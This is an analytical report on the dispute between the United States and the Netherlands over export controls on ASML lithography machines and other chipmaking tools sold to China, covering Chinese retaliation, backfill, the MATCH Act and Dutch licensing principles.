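The affair showed that China is willing to retaliate against a Dutch decision within days, and that a shortage of cheap parts can do a lot of damage. A carmaker that lacks one inexpensive transistor may be unable to finish the car. The Netherlands has a small car industry, and much of the damage fell on manufacturers in Germany, Japan and North America, whose governments had not made the decision. Because the dispute was about ownership, it cannot show how China would respond to a ban on servicing scanners.

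### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

China has similar leverage over raw materials. It produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some power and radio chips, and much of its germanium, which is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its first list of controlled chipmaking tools, China announced that exporters of either material would need licences. The timing suggests that China was responding to Western chip controls, although the rule applied to exports to every country.

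In December 2024, one day after Washington announced another round of chip controls, China banned exports of both metals to American buyers, while Dutch buyers remained under the ordinary licence system. China suspended the ban in November 2025. An ally that keeps some distance from American policy may hope for the same milder treatment, which gives it a reason not to align that is separate from its own sales.

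Rare earths could affect ASML more directly. These metals go into strong magnets, and a lithography machine needs powerful magnetic motors to move wafers quickly and precisely. In October 2025 China announced controls that would have covered even some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. ASML prepared for delays and had enough material for the next couple of months, according to The Edge Singapore. In November China suspended the controls for a year as part of a truce with the United States.

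A shortage of an essential material would affect every machine ASML makes, including EUV machines for Taiwan and South Korea. At the 2026 rate, ASML's sales are about 3.7 billion euros a month, so a two-month stoppage would hold up as much revenue as the top of Morningstar's range for a full year of lost Chinese sales. Much of that revenue would be delayed rather than lost, because customers would still want the machines. But ASML could not make up the shortfall by selling to other customers, because it would have no machines to ship.

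China's leverage has limits. Companies can build up stocks and find other suppliers, and each export block gives them more reason to do so. China also needs foreign chipmaking tools, and cutting off ASML's materials would give the Dutch government less reason to keep licensing them. IO+ reports that observers expect China to retaliate against the MATCH Act, possibly by restricting raw materials. China could also use recent decrees that threaten foreign companies with penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

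### The exposure argument

The case for treating exposure as the cause of the disagreement can be set out in four steps:

1. The cost of a control falls on the country whose company loses the sale.
2. All the allies share the security benefit.
3. Each government compares its own cost with its own benefit.
4. So the government with the most exposed company will want the narrowest control.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a ban on servicing costs the Netherlands 5 and benefits the Netherlands, Japan and the United States by 4 each. Together the three gain 7 (12 in benefits minus the cost of 5), but the Netherlands loses 1 and will refuse. Now suppose a narrower control costs the Netherlands 1 and benefits each country by 2. The Netherlands gains 1 and accepts, although the group gains only 5.

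Under the ban, Japan and the United States together gain 8 and the Netherlands loses 1. Under the narrower control, Japan and the United States together gain 4 and the Netherlands gains 1. Japan and the United States could therefore pay the Netherlands 3 to accept the ban, and all three countries could end up better off than under the narrower control.

The first step is only partly true. Some of ASML's losses would fall abroad, on German suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, its American operations and shareholders worldwide. Foreign chipmakers might benefit during a shortage, since they could buy machines that would otherwise have gone to China. Retaliation spreads the losses further, to companies in other countries, as it did with Honda. The loss could also grow if a company in another country made the sales that ASML gave up, a problem known as backfill.

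The allies may not benefit equally either. As China's main military rival, the United States has more to gain from slowing Chinese progress in AI. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, argues that the allies have a common interest. He told a Dutch newspaper that China will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, according to IO+. If Moolenaar is right, ASML would lose much of its Chinese business even without a ban, so the sales figures overstate the cost of a ban.

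Critics of the bill say a ban could instead speed up the competition that Moolenaar fears, because Chinese companies cut off from maintenance could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they have. Neither side can yet prove its case, but a government that doubts the benefit of a broad control has reason to prefer a narrow one, even if the broad one would cost it little. The United States adds to the doubt by making exceptions, such as letting Nvidia go on selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

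The third step leaves out exposure to the United States. ASML's sales of goods and services there were 4.1 billion euros in 2025, and it needs American technology for its machines. Losing that technology could endanger sales to every country, not just China. A Dutch government that thought only about money might accept a costly American demand because refusing could cost more.

American toolmakers depend on China at least as heavily as ASML does, yet their government has adopted the strictest controls, which further complicates the conclusion. This is partly because these companies are small relative to the US economy, so a bad year for Lam Research is not a national problem. The companies' interests also change once their own government has restricted their sales, because they then gain if foreign rivals lose those sales too.

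### Dutch opposition in 2026

Dutch opposition hardened even as China's share of ASML's sales fell and other customers queued for machines, which suggests that trade exposure alone does not decide policy. In April the Dutch foreign ministry told Techzine that it was not its place to comment on other countries' draft laws. Trade minister Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill, and in November he told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far". In December Prime Minister Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules, and Sjoerdsma left for Washington again.

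This is weaker evidence against the exposure argument than it looks. China's share fell much more than its spending did, so ASML may have almost as many euros at stake as before. The threat also became more immediate. Ministers can more easily ignore a bill that two senators have just introduced, which may never pass, than the same bill inside the annual defence legislation. The MATCH Act would also go much further than earlier controls. Sjoerdsma said it could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all.

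Still, money alone does not explain what the ministers say. Sjoerdsma's complaint about being dictated to would apply even to a bill that cost ASML nothing, as would Jetten's claim that Europe must decide its own economic future. But governments often present commercial interests as principles, so the speeches do not prove that sovereignty matters more than sales. An American offer to cover ASML's losses in full would be a better test, because the Netherlands would accept it if exposure were the whole explanation.

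## What happens when only some allies restrict a tool

An American offer to cover ASML's losses would be worth making only if a Dutch refusal to sell kept machines out of Chinese fabs, and that depends on what else the fabs could buy. If an American company stops selling an etching tool to a fab in Shanghai and a Japanese company takes the order, the American company loses a sale but the fab loses almost nothing. This is called backfill, when one supplier gives up sales under an export control and another supplier makes them instead. The risk of backfill is a main American argument for making allies match US rules, but the argument is much stronger for some chipmaking tools than for others.

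### Backfill, stockpiling and smuggling

Backfill is legal because the second supplier's government has not restricted the sale. It starts after a rule takes effect and can go on for years.

A fab that expects a ban stockpiles by ordering more machines than it needs from its usual supplier before the rule takes effect. The supplier's sales rise before the ban and fall afterwards, even if no competitor takes any of its business.

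A banned fab might smuggle in a machine by buying it through a front company or getting it from a fab that is allowed to buy one. In either case, the supplier's accounts can look normal because they show a sale to a permitted customer.

| | When it happens | Who sells | Legal? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backfill | After the rule | A rival in another country | Yes | Matching controls |
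| Stockpiling | Before the rule | The usual supplier | Yes | Faster rules with less warning |
| Smuggling | After the rule | A middleman or a permitted buyer | No | Inspections and tracking |

### When two allies sell the same tool

Suppose two allied countries each earn 10 from selling the same kind of tool to China. Each values cutting China off completely at 12 because of the security benefit. If only one stops selling, the other gains 8 in extra sales, Chinese fabs still get most of the tools they want, and neither country gets the security benefit.

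| | B sells | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A sells | A 10, B 10 | A 18, B 0 |
| A stops | A 0, B 18 | A 12, B 12 |

Country A does better by selling, whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 0 if B sells, and 18 instead of 12 if B stops. B faces the same choice, so both sell and get 10 each, although each would get 12 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise to stop selling would not be enough, because each country would gain 6 by breaking it. The two countries need a penalty of more than 6 for selling and a way to find out who has sold.

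The United States has already restricted many of its own tools, which in this example leaves it with 0 and its ally with 18. If both stopped selling, each would get 12. The United States could therefore pay the ally a little over 6 to stop and still come out ahead, or threaten it with a loss of more than 6 if it keeps selling. It could also threaten to resume its own sales, which would cut the ally's payoff to 10 and make a joint stop attractive. But few allies would believe that threat from a government that calls the sales a danger to national security.

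### When one ally is the only supplier

Now suppose that only one country makes the tool. That country earns 10 from selling it to China and values denying it to China at 6, while its ally values denial at 12. The supplier can deny China the tool without anyone's help, but it would give up 10 to get 6, so it sells.

The ally can change this by paying the supplier more than 4 or by threatening it with a loss of more than 4. Any payment between 4 and 12 leaves both better off than before. A successful threat produces the same denial but leaves the supplier worse off than before. The supplier ends up with 6 after a threat of 5, compared with 11 after a payment of 5. It therefore has good reason to object to a threat even if it would have accepted payment to withhold the same machines.

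The supplier and the ally disagree over how much denying the tool is worth and who should pay for it. Because backfill plays no part, the supplier cannot justify its sales by saying that someone else would make them, and the ally cannot complain that its own companies are losing business.

### Etching tools and immersion scanners

Etching and deposition tools fit the example with two suppliers. The American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron for many of the same orders, so the effect of either country's controls depends partly on whether the other country restricts the same tools.

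But companies outside the alliance also make these tools. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are good enough, or nearly good enough, for advanced chips, though they may process fewer wafers an hour and Chinese companies could not quickly replace a whole fleet. Chinese toolmakers of all kinds raised their share of their home market from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), they now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, though this shows little because KLA mainly makes inspection and measuring equipment.

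Chinese competition could undo a joint halt to sales. If Chinese-made tools filled enough of the gap to cut the value of denial from 12 to 9, both allies would do better by selling and would no longer face a dilemma.

Immersion DUV is much closer to the example with one supplier. ASML has 98.7 per cent of that market, according to a forecast quoted in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. Nikon sells immersion machines too, so Japan would have to join a complete ban. But Nikon could not quickly replace ASML, so Chinese fabs would have few alternatives if the Netherlands refused to sell to them. No American company makes these machines, so continued Dutch sales take no scanner orders from an American rival.

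### What Chinese fabs bought from 2022 to 2024

The most detailed figures are in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025 by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Moolenaar chairs. The committee's staff obtained sales data from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which together have an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment.

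Chinese customers spent 38 billion dollars with the five companies in the 2024 financial year, up 66 per cent from about 23 billion in 2022. Washington introduced its controls on advanced fabs in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023, so purchases grew as more countries imposed controls. ASML's Chinese sales in 2024 were about 11.6 billion dollars at the committee's exchange rate, or 31 per cent of the total. The other 26 billion went to Tokyo Electron and the three American companies.

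The committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on at least one of three US lists that limit exports, limit investment or name suppliers of the Chinese military. Dutch and Japanese companies could often sell to them legally. The 2022 figures below are calculated from the committee's percentage changes.

| Sales to companies already restricted at the time, billion dollars | 2022 | 2024 |
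|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | about 1.8 | 0.79 |
| Tokyo Electron and ASML | under 1.4 | 4.21 |

American sales fell by more than half while allied sales at least tripled. Only part of the allied sales could have been backfill, because ASML made 2.98 billion of the 4.21 billion, and most of its business is lithography, in which it has no American rival. Tokyo Electron made the other 1.23 billion, which is roughly the most that could have replaced American tools at these companies in 2024 and about 3 per cent of what China spent with the five toolmakers.

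The US lists of restricted companies also grew, so part of the allied increase comes from a change in what the committee counted. Washington restricted the memory maker YMTC in December 2022. The 2024 figure therefore includes an ASML machine sold to YMTC in summer 2024, but the 2022 figure excludes one sold in summer 2022.

Companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025 accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined revenue in 2024, and 20 per cent of Lam Research's and KLA's. (The committee left out Applied Materials because its data were not comparable.) But the American companies made most of these sales before Washington listed the buyers. Sales to companies already on a list came to 2 per cent of revenue for the two American companies and 9 per cent for the two allied ones.

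Lam Research illustrates how this can happen without any foreign competitor. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all buyers on the February 2025 list rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new Chinese companies were buying in place of the restricted ones. If Japan had copied the US list, it would have missed these buyers too.

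Washington also approved many sales to SMIC after listing it in December 2020. Two toolmakers applied for a total of 262 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. US officials approved 149 and refused 27, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The approvals were probably for older kinds of equipment, since US policy at the time was to refuse only tools that advanced chips specifically required.

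### The rush for scanners

The committee's figures for ASML, which count machines instead of money, show how much of its output went to China.

| China's share of ASML machines sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography (without water) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Chinese fabs also switched to a less accurate immersion model from the same company after the Dutch restrictions. Their orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Some of that increase was probably stockpiling before the Dutch licence requirement for the NXT:1980i began that September, although annual order totals cannot separate stockpiling from ordinary demand.

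Some toolmakers gave the committee another explanation. They said customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, which freed capacity to ship orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. This fits the fall in ASML's sales outside China in 2024. If the explanation is right, part of the boom would have happened without any controls.

The boom has since faded. China accounted for about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Earlier stockpiling could explain China's smaller share, but so could strong demand from other countries.

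### What SMIC makes with its scanners

By 2023 SMIC was using DUV machines to make chips for Huawei at the 7-nanometre level. The phone processor that Ahmad and Wagner took apart is a more recent example. Export controls have not kept SMIC from making advanced chips, but it is harder to determine how many it can make.

Public estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 vary widely. A US official put its output of Ascend processors at no more than 200,000. Press reports implied the equivalent of 250,000 of the 910C, Huawei's most powerful model at the time, and one analysis gave 800,000. The committee expected American companies to produce and install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year. On these figures, Huawei's output was between 1.4 and 5.7 per cent of the American total. Nvidia's best processors were also two to four times as powerful as the 910C.

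The difference may also reflect a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory chips that AI processors need. In the analysis with the highest estimate, Huawei's output drops to about 300,000 in 2026 if that memory remains scarce. In that case, more scanners at SMIC would add few AI processors in the short run. Additional scanners could matter more at CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that plans to expand into high-bandwidth memory.

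The committee says that ASML's better immersion machines can be used to make chips at the 5-nanometre level and in some cases at 3. ASML told it that this would also require advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that too few of the chips would probably work for the process to make economic sense. Both claims can be true, because a state that wants its own AI chips may pay for a process that an ordinary company would abandon. But every defective wafer still takes up scanner time, so the number of machines limits output.

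### Chinese lithography in 2026

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. A day later, Potkin's Reuters story *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had absorbed teams from several Chinese lithography start-ups. Both reports relied on anonymous sources. ASML's shares fell by about 10 per cent in two days, and the company lost more than 60 billion euros in market value, according to Reuters' *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*.

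The planned output is small. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* gives a target of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, another contract chipmaker. Twenty machines would replace less than a third of the 70 or so that Chinese customers bought from ASML in 2025.

According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, the Chinese machines also perform worse than ASML's and are less reliable, some critical parts come from Japan, and a fab may need months to get one ready for production. The supply of materials is another weakness, as Chinese companies have less than 1 per cent of the market for the resist that immersion machines use (James, 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). Potkin describes the new production as a win for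 Beijing that poses no immediate commercial threat.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Production began about a month later. Five machines are hardly a commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right, but a policy that relies on China needing another ten years now looks riskier than it did in the spring.

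China has made more progress with simpler equipment. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) exhibited models of two new scanners in November 2026 and said that over 90 per cent of their key components were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 reports in *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026) (roughly, "Major breakthrough: model of China's new-generation lithography machine unveiled") that SMEE's machines have processed more than 10 million wafers and are available for work over 92 per cent of the time. It adds that their alignment accuracy and speed are still catching up with those of foreign machines.

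Both SMEE models are dry machines, one using light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres and the other 365. The Rayleigh formula gives the 248-nanometre model a resolution limit of 62 nanometres, compared with 36 for an immersion machine, so neither model can replace the immersion scanners at the centre of the dispute. They do threaten sales of ASML's dry machines, almost two-thirds of which went to China in 2024.

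China's EUV machine is still a prototype that has made no chips, and one analyst says it is at a similar stage to ASML's in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*.

Chinese-made scanners could eventually leave the Netherlands and the United States with no deal that both would accept. In the example with one supplier, denying China the machines was worth 6 to the supplier and 12 to its ally. If Chinese machines replaced half of what a ban withheld, those values would fall to 3 and 6. The supplier would then want more than 7 to give up sales worth 10, and the ally would pay at most 6. If they replaced only a quarter, the supplier would want more than 5.5 and the ally would pay up to 9, so they could still agree. These figures assume that the supplier's sales would still be worth 10 without a ban. If Chinese machines also took orders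 from the supplier, it would have less to lose from a ban and might accept a smaller payment.

### Arguments for closing the gap

Moolenaar wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio in April 2026 about the NXT:1965i, an immersion machine that ASML reportedly planned to ship to China by the end of the year. In the letter, summarised in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), he asked that the Netherlands treat it at least as strictly as the more capable NXT:1980i at every Chinese fab. He argued that the shipments would otherwise speed up Chinese production of AI chips.

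A fab could use immersion machines outside the Dutch list to raise its output of advanced chips. These machines align patterns less accurately than the NXT:1980i, which makes them poorly suited to multiple patterning, but most layers of an advanced chip do not need the finest patterns. The fab could print those layers on the weaker machines and reserve its better scanners for the critical layers. Moolenaar's concern is therefore reasonable, although how serious it is depends on how many of these machines ASML ships and where they go.

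Supporters of the MATCH Act also say that China will not be able to replace the tools for a long time. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Brian Mast, who chairs the committee, said that without them "China can't make their own chips", and probably would not be able to for years. Michael Baumgartner, who introduced the bill in the House, wants the allies to move "in lockstep". The July reports weaken Mast's claim for immersion machines, but the output targets are so low that Chinese fabs will depend on ASML for some time. The claim about etching tools was already doubtful in April.

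The committee also argues that it is unfair for the US ban on servicing tools at advanced Chinese fabs to bind only American companies, and it wants toolmakers in every allied country to share the losses. The complaint is reasonable in the case of Tokyo Electron, which could win customers from Lam Research or Applied Materials by offering better support. It is weaker in the case of ASML, whose service contracts for lithography machines take no comparable business from an American company.

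The committee's most ambitious proposal is to control nearly all the equipment a modern fab uses, including every tool that handles 300-millimetre wafers. It argues that if the allies restrict only a few tools, Chinese companies can copy those while Chinese fabs keep buying everything else abroad. The fabs stay busy and give Chinese toolmakers customers and technical feedback. A complete ban would force China to develop every tool at once, with fewer working fabs to test them in. But it would also leave the remaining fabs with only Chinese tools to buy. Where those are nearly good enough, as in etching, the fabs could switch and Chinese toolmakers would gain customers. In lithography, where Chinese tools are far behind, production would be more likely to stall.

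### Arguments against closing it

Opponents reply that tighter controls would speed up this kind of switch. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that further restrictions on DUV machines could increase China's own capacity and reduce ASML's market share. A fab has little reason to spend months adjusting a worse Chinese scanner unless it can no longer buy from ASML.

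The committee answers that China is already trying as hard as it can. A Chinese plan from 2015, years before the main controls, called for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The state's chip investment fund has raised about 100 billion dollars in three rounds, and the committee doubts that Chinese toolmakers could make good use of much more money. In December 2025 China also told its fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. CSIS cites that rule as a sign of China's ambitions, but the rule also implies that Chinese toolmakers will gain customers whether or not the allies restrict exports.

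The committee is probably right that China would not give up its plans to build its own lithography machines if ASML kept selling. But a ban could still speed up those plans, because it would make Chinese fabs more willing to test unfinished domestic machines, and money cannot replace that testing. An ally that imposes a ban would therefore slow Chinese chip production now but might face a Chinese competitor sooner. A government that expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive will accept that trade-off more readily than one concerned with ASML's business in 2040.

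A related objection is that Chinese sales help pay for research. If ASML earns less, it has less to spend on developing new machines, and the allied lead could shrink. In December 2026, the Dutch parliament made a broader version of this point, warning Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it aims to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

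In its reply, the committee quotes ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said in 2022 that if China were shut out, chipmakers would build the fabs elsewhere, and that this "doesn't change the 2030 picture that much", though he allowed for a temporary setback. Demand in 2026 supports his view. Even in a weak year, ASML could protect its research budget by cutting other spending or getting help from governments. The committee suggests joint investment in the industry as part of a deal.

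CSIS adds that sales create leverage, because a country that depends on foreign machines has something to lose in a crisis. The United States and its allies give up that threat once they stop selling. The committee also wants to preserve the ability to cut China off, but it thinks the sales are helping China escape its dependence. The need for spare parts and servicing partly supports the case for selling, since a fab with more ASML scanners needs more of both, but the threat to withhold parts weakens with each year that Chinese suppliers have to prepare for it.

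The last objection concerns memory chips. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML equipment, and CSIS warns that cutting them off during a worldwide shortage would raise memory prices further. Prices had already risen by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The committee has suggested letting toolmakers continue to service existing lines for older kinds of chips, provided they pose no major security risk. That would soften the effect on ordinary electronics but would not help the most advanced memory lines, which are the ones AI companies care about and Washington most wants to restrict.

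### The allegation about an EUV machine

In June 2026 the dispute turned to smuggling. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told senior ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Unnamed US officials also said there were signs that ASML was not acting in good faith, and mentioned exports of EUV-related equipment. They declined to show Bloomberg any evidence, saying the information was sensitive, and the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof.

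ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. It argued that because a machine weighs about 180 tonnes, is roughly the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing, nobody could move one, let alone run it, without the company knowing. This argument is persuasive for a complete, working machine but less so for individual parts, which are easier to hide. For parts, the public has only ASML's denial and the officials' unsupported suspicion.

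Dutch MP Hoogeveen, of the right-wing party JA21, asked the government whether the United States had shared any proof. Sjoerdsma (2026) replied on 10 July, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* ("Answers to questions from MP Hoogeveen"), that the authorities act when they have reason to and had none at the time. He would not say whether Washington had shared information, or discuss contacts with individual companies. He agreed that the Netherlands should listen to its partners but should not let unproven allegations or foreign pressure steer its export controls.

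Sjoerdsma's answer does not make clear whether Dutch officials investigated the claim and found it false or received nothing they could investigate. Even if the allegation were true, it would be a weak argument for matching US rules, because the Netherlands already blocks EUV sales to China. Better tracking of machines and parts would address the alleged problem more directly than a longer control list.

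## The Dutch position on lithography exports

The Netherlands has tightened its controls on lithography machines several times since 2019, usually after the United States asked it to or changed its own rules. Dutch ministers maintain that these decisions were their own, and in 2026 they went to Washington repeatedly to defend their right to decide on further controls themselves. They base much of their opposition to the MATCH Act on principles about how export controls should work, and their earlier decisions show how closely they have followed those principles.

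### The decisions from 2019 to 2025

The Dutch government could keep EUV machines out of China without a new rule, because the machines were already on the EU control list and ASML needed a licence to export one. In 2018 it gave ASML a licence for a delivery to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the delivery for months, and the government let the licence expire in 2019, as Reuters reported in January 2020. The government did not announce a ban, but it has not approved an EUV machine for China since. ASML has never shipped one there, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

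The EU list did not cover immersion DUV machines, so controlling them required a new rule. Washington introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. On 8 March, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher told parliament that the Netherlands would control the most advanced immersion machines and some deposition tools. Her letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023) (roughly, "Letter from the minister for foreign trade and development cooperation"), names neither China nor the United States. It cites technological developments and the "geopolitical context", and adds that talks with international partners had also pointed to the need for controls. The new controls took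 effect on 1 September 2023.

In October 2023 the United States restricted two ASML models that the Dutch list had left out, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for both models on 7 September 2024. Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, said that technological progress had increased the security risks of exporting them. The United States announced another round of controls in December 2024. The next month Klever announced a further extension of the Dutch controls, again on security grounds, which took effect on 1 April 2025.

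In November 2025, the Dutch ministry removed several controls from its national list because the EU had added them to its common list. ASML still needed a licence from the Dutch government to export the same machines.

| What came first | Dutch decision | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lobbying against an EUV delivery, from 2018 | Let the export licence expire | 2019 | About a year |
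| US controls on chipmaking tools, October 2022 | Control the most accurate immersion machines and some other tools | 1 September 2023 | Nearly 11 months |
| US controls on two more ASML models, October 2023 | Control the same two models | 7 September 2024 | Nearly 11 months |
| More US controls, December 2024 | Control more deposition, cleaning, measuring and inspection tools | 1 April 2025 | 4 months |
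| EU adoption of some Dutch controls, November 2025 | Remove them from the national list | November 2025 | Days |

### The three goals behind the licences

Schreinemacher's letter sets out three goals, which the government had first presented to parliament in December 2022:

- to stop Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as military operations or weapons of mass destruction
- to prevent undesirable strategic dependence in the long term
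- to preserve Dutch technological leadership

Officials consider the risk to all three goals when they assess a licence application. They look at the machine's characteristics and possible uses, the end user and the country of destination. The letter takes national and international security as the starting point but does not rank the goals.

The goals can conflict. If SMIC wanted to buy an immersion machine, the first goal would count against the sale because the chips could end up in military systems. The third goal could support either decision, since the sale would help fund ASML's research but also give a potential competitor another machine to study. Reasonable officials could disagree about which effect mattered more.

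By 2026 the government was describing its aims more narrowly. In ministerial answers that year, it cited preventing the spread of weapons and undesirable end uses, and said that national security considerations were decisive. The answers do not mention strategic dependence or technological leadership. Legal caution may partly explain the change. EU law lets member states add national controls for public security or human rights, and protecting a commercial lead would be hard to defend on either ground.

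The narrower wording also helps the government answer the common suspicion that it approves sales to China because ASML needs the money. Ministers can reply that security decides each application. But commercial interests still affect which machines go on the list. Schreinemacher wrote that the government had chosen the new controls with the aim of avoiding unnecessary disruption to supply chains and keeping international competition fair.

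### The principles in the 2026 answers

Michiel Hoogeveen, the JA21 MP who later asked about the alleged EUV machine in China, sent the government questions about the MATCH Act on 10 April 2026. The reply of 12 May, recorded by Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* ("Questions from MP Hoogeveen to the ministers of foreign trade"), sets out five principles. Sjoerdsma (2026) repeated them on 15 June in answers to further questions:

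- Controls are country-neutral. The rule names no target country, so ASML needs a licence whether a listed machine is going to Shanghai or Seoul.
- Officials judge applications case by case, each on its own merits.
- Export control is not an export ban. The government can approve the sale of a listed machine.
- Measures are "surgical". They cover specific technologies that pose a risk to national security and leave other trade alone.
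- Each country is responsible for its own laws. The Netherlands therefore opposes laws that one country applies to exports from another.

Sjoerdsma says the first three follow from the EU's regulation on dual-use goods. The last is a general view about international relations that would apply equally to a foreign banking law.

The MATCH Act conflicts with all five. As Sjoerdsma described the bill in May and June, it would have allies adopt countrywide controls on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any other country the US State Department considers a concern. Officials would refuse licences by default. The same default would apply to servicing at certain factories, even for machines delivered years ago. If allies did not agree in time, the United States could apply its own rules to their exports.

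The starting assumption matters most when officials know little about the buyer. Suppose ASML applies to sell an NXT:1980i to the Chinese factory that makes chips for car brakes. Dutch officials find no evidence that the factory plans to make advanced processors, but they cannot rule it out. If they judge the application on its merits, they might approve it with conditions. If they start from refusal, ASML has to give them a strong reason to approve it, and the lack of evidence against the factory will probably not be enough. Since officials can rarely be certain what a fab will do with a machine over 20 years, the starting assumption could determine the outcome of many applications.

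Whether the controls are "surgical" is harder to test. The ministry's forecasts of 24 applications under the first list and nine under the 2024 extension support the description, since these are small numbers for a country that exports as much as the Netherlands. But the government extended the list twice in 19 months, and it now covers equipment that makes a scanner as little as 1 per cent faster. Each addition was narrow, as the principle requires, but the principle doesn't limit the number of additions, and together they cover a good deal of what an advanced fab needs.

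### Country-neutral rules and Chinese buyers

Any Dutch control on immersion machines affects China more than other countries, because China buys so many of them. Most of the other large buyers are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan, where the Dutch government has little reason to fear military use of the chips. A licence requirement means some paperwork and delay for those buyers, while a Chinese buyer may not get the machine.

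Critics can reasonably say that a rule with such uneven effects is in effect a control on China. The government answers that it assesses the technology, the use and the buyer, and would refuse a dangerous sale to any country. It has never said that officials ignore the destination, and Schreinemacher's letter lists destination among the factors they consider. The text of the rule is therefore neutral, but decisions under it can still differ between countries.

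An application in which only the country differed would test whether Dutch officials decide by location. For example, a South Korean memory maker that uses EUV machines at home might apply to install one in its Chinese fab. If officials approved the machine for South Korea but refused it for China, location would be the reason, since the company, machine and chips would be the same. Officials might fear that the technology would leak or that the Chinese government would seize the machine, but those risks would apply to every fab in China.

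For EUV, the outcome looks like a countrywide ban. The government has approved no machine for China in seven years, so probably not every potential buyer had a real chance of a licence. The outcome for immersion DUV is different. Chinese customers bought about 70 of these machines from ASML in 2025, when the Dutch list covered both ASML's most accurate models and the NXT:1980i. The government stopped deliveries to some customers at the end of 2023 but let others continue, which is consistent with case-by-case review, although outsiders cannot check the reasons.

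Country-neutral wording has practical uses even when officials treat countries differently. A dealer sending a listed scanner to China through Malaysia needs a licence for the shipment to Malaysia, whereas a rule that named only China might not apply until the second leg. The government can also become stricter or more lenient without publishing a new rule. This flexibility is one of the things American critics dislike, because it lets the government quietly approve sales to Chinese buyers.

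The wording has given the Netherlands little diplomatic protection. China condemned the 2024 extension even though the rule did not mention it.

### How independent the decisions were

The sequence of decisions is awkward for a government that says it sets its own policy, most clearly in the case of the September 2024 extension. When the government drew up its first list, it considered which immersion machines were dangerous enough to control and left out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States restricted those two models a few months later, and the Netherlands did the same within a year.

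The Dutch government says the risk had changed, and some evidence supports this. In August 2023, two months after the first Dutch list appeared, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV. The US and Dutch governments could have reached the same conclusion from that chip, with the Dutch taking longer. This doesn't explain why Washington acted first every time, but the order of events alone does not prove that the Dutch were obeying Washington.

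The 2024 extension moved ASML's applications for the two models from Washington to The Hague. The Dutch government may therefore have copied the stricter American rule partly to regain authority over these exports.

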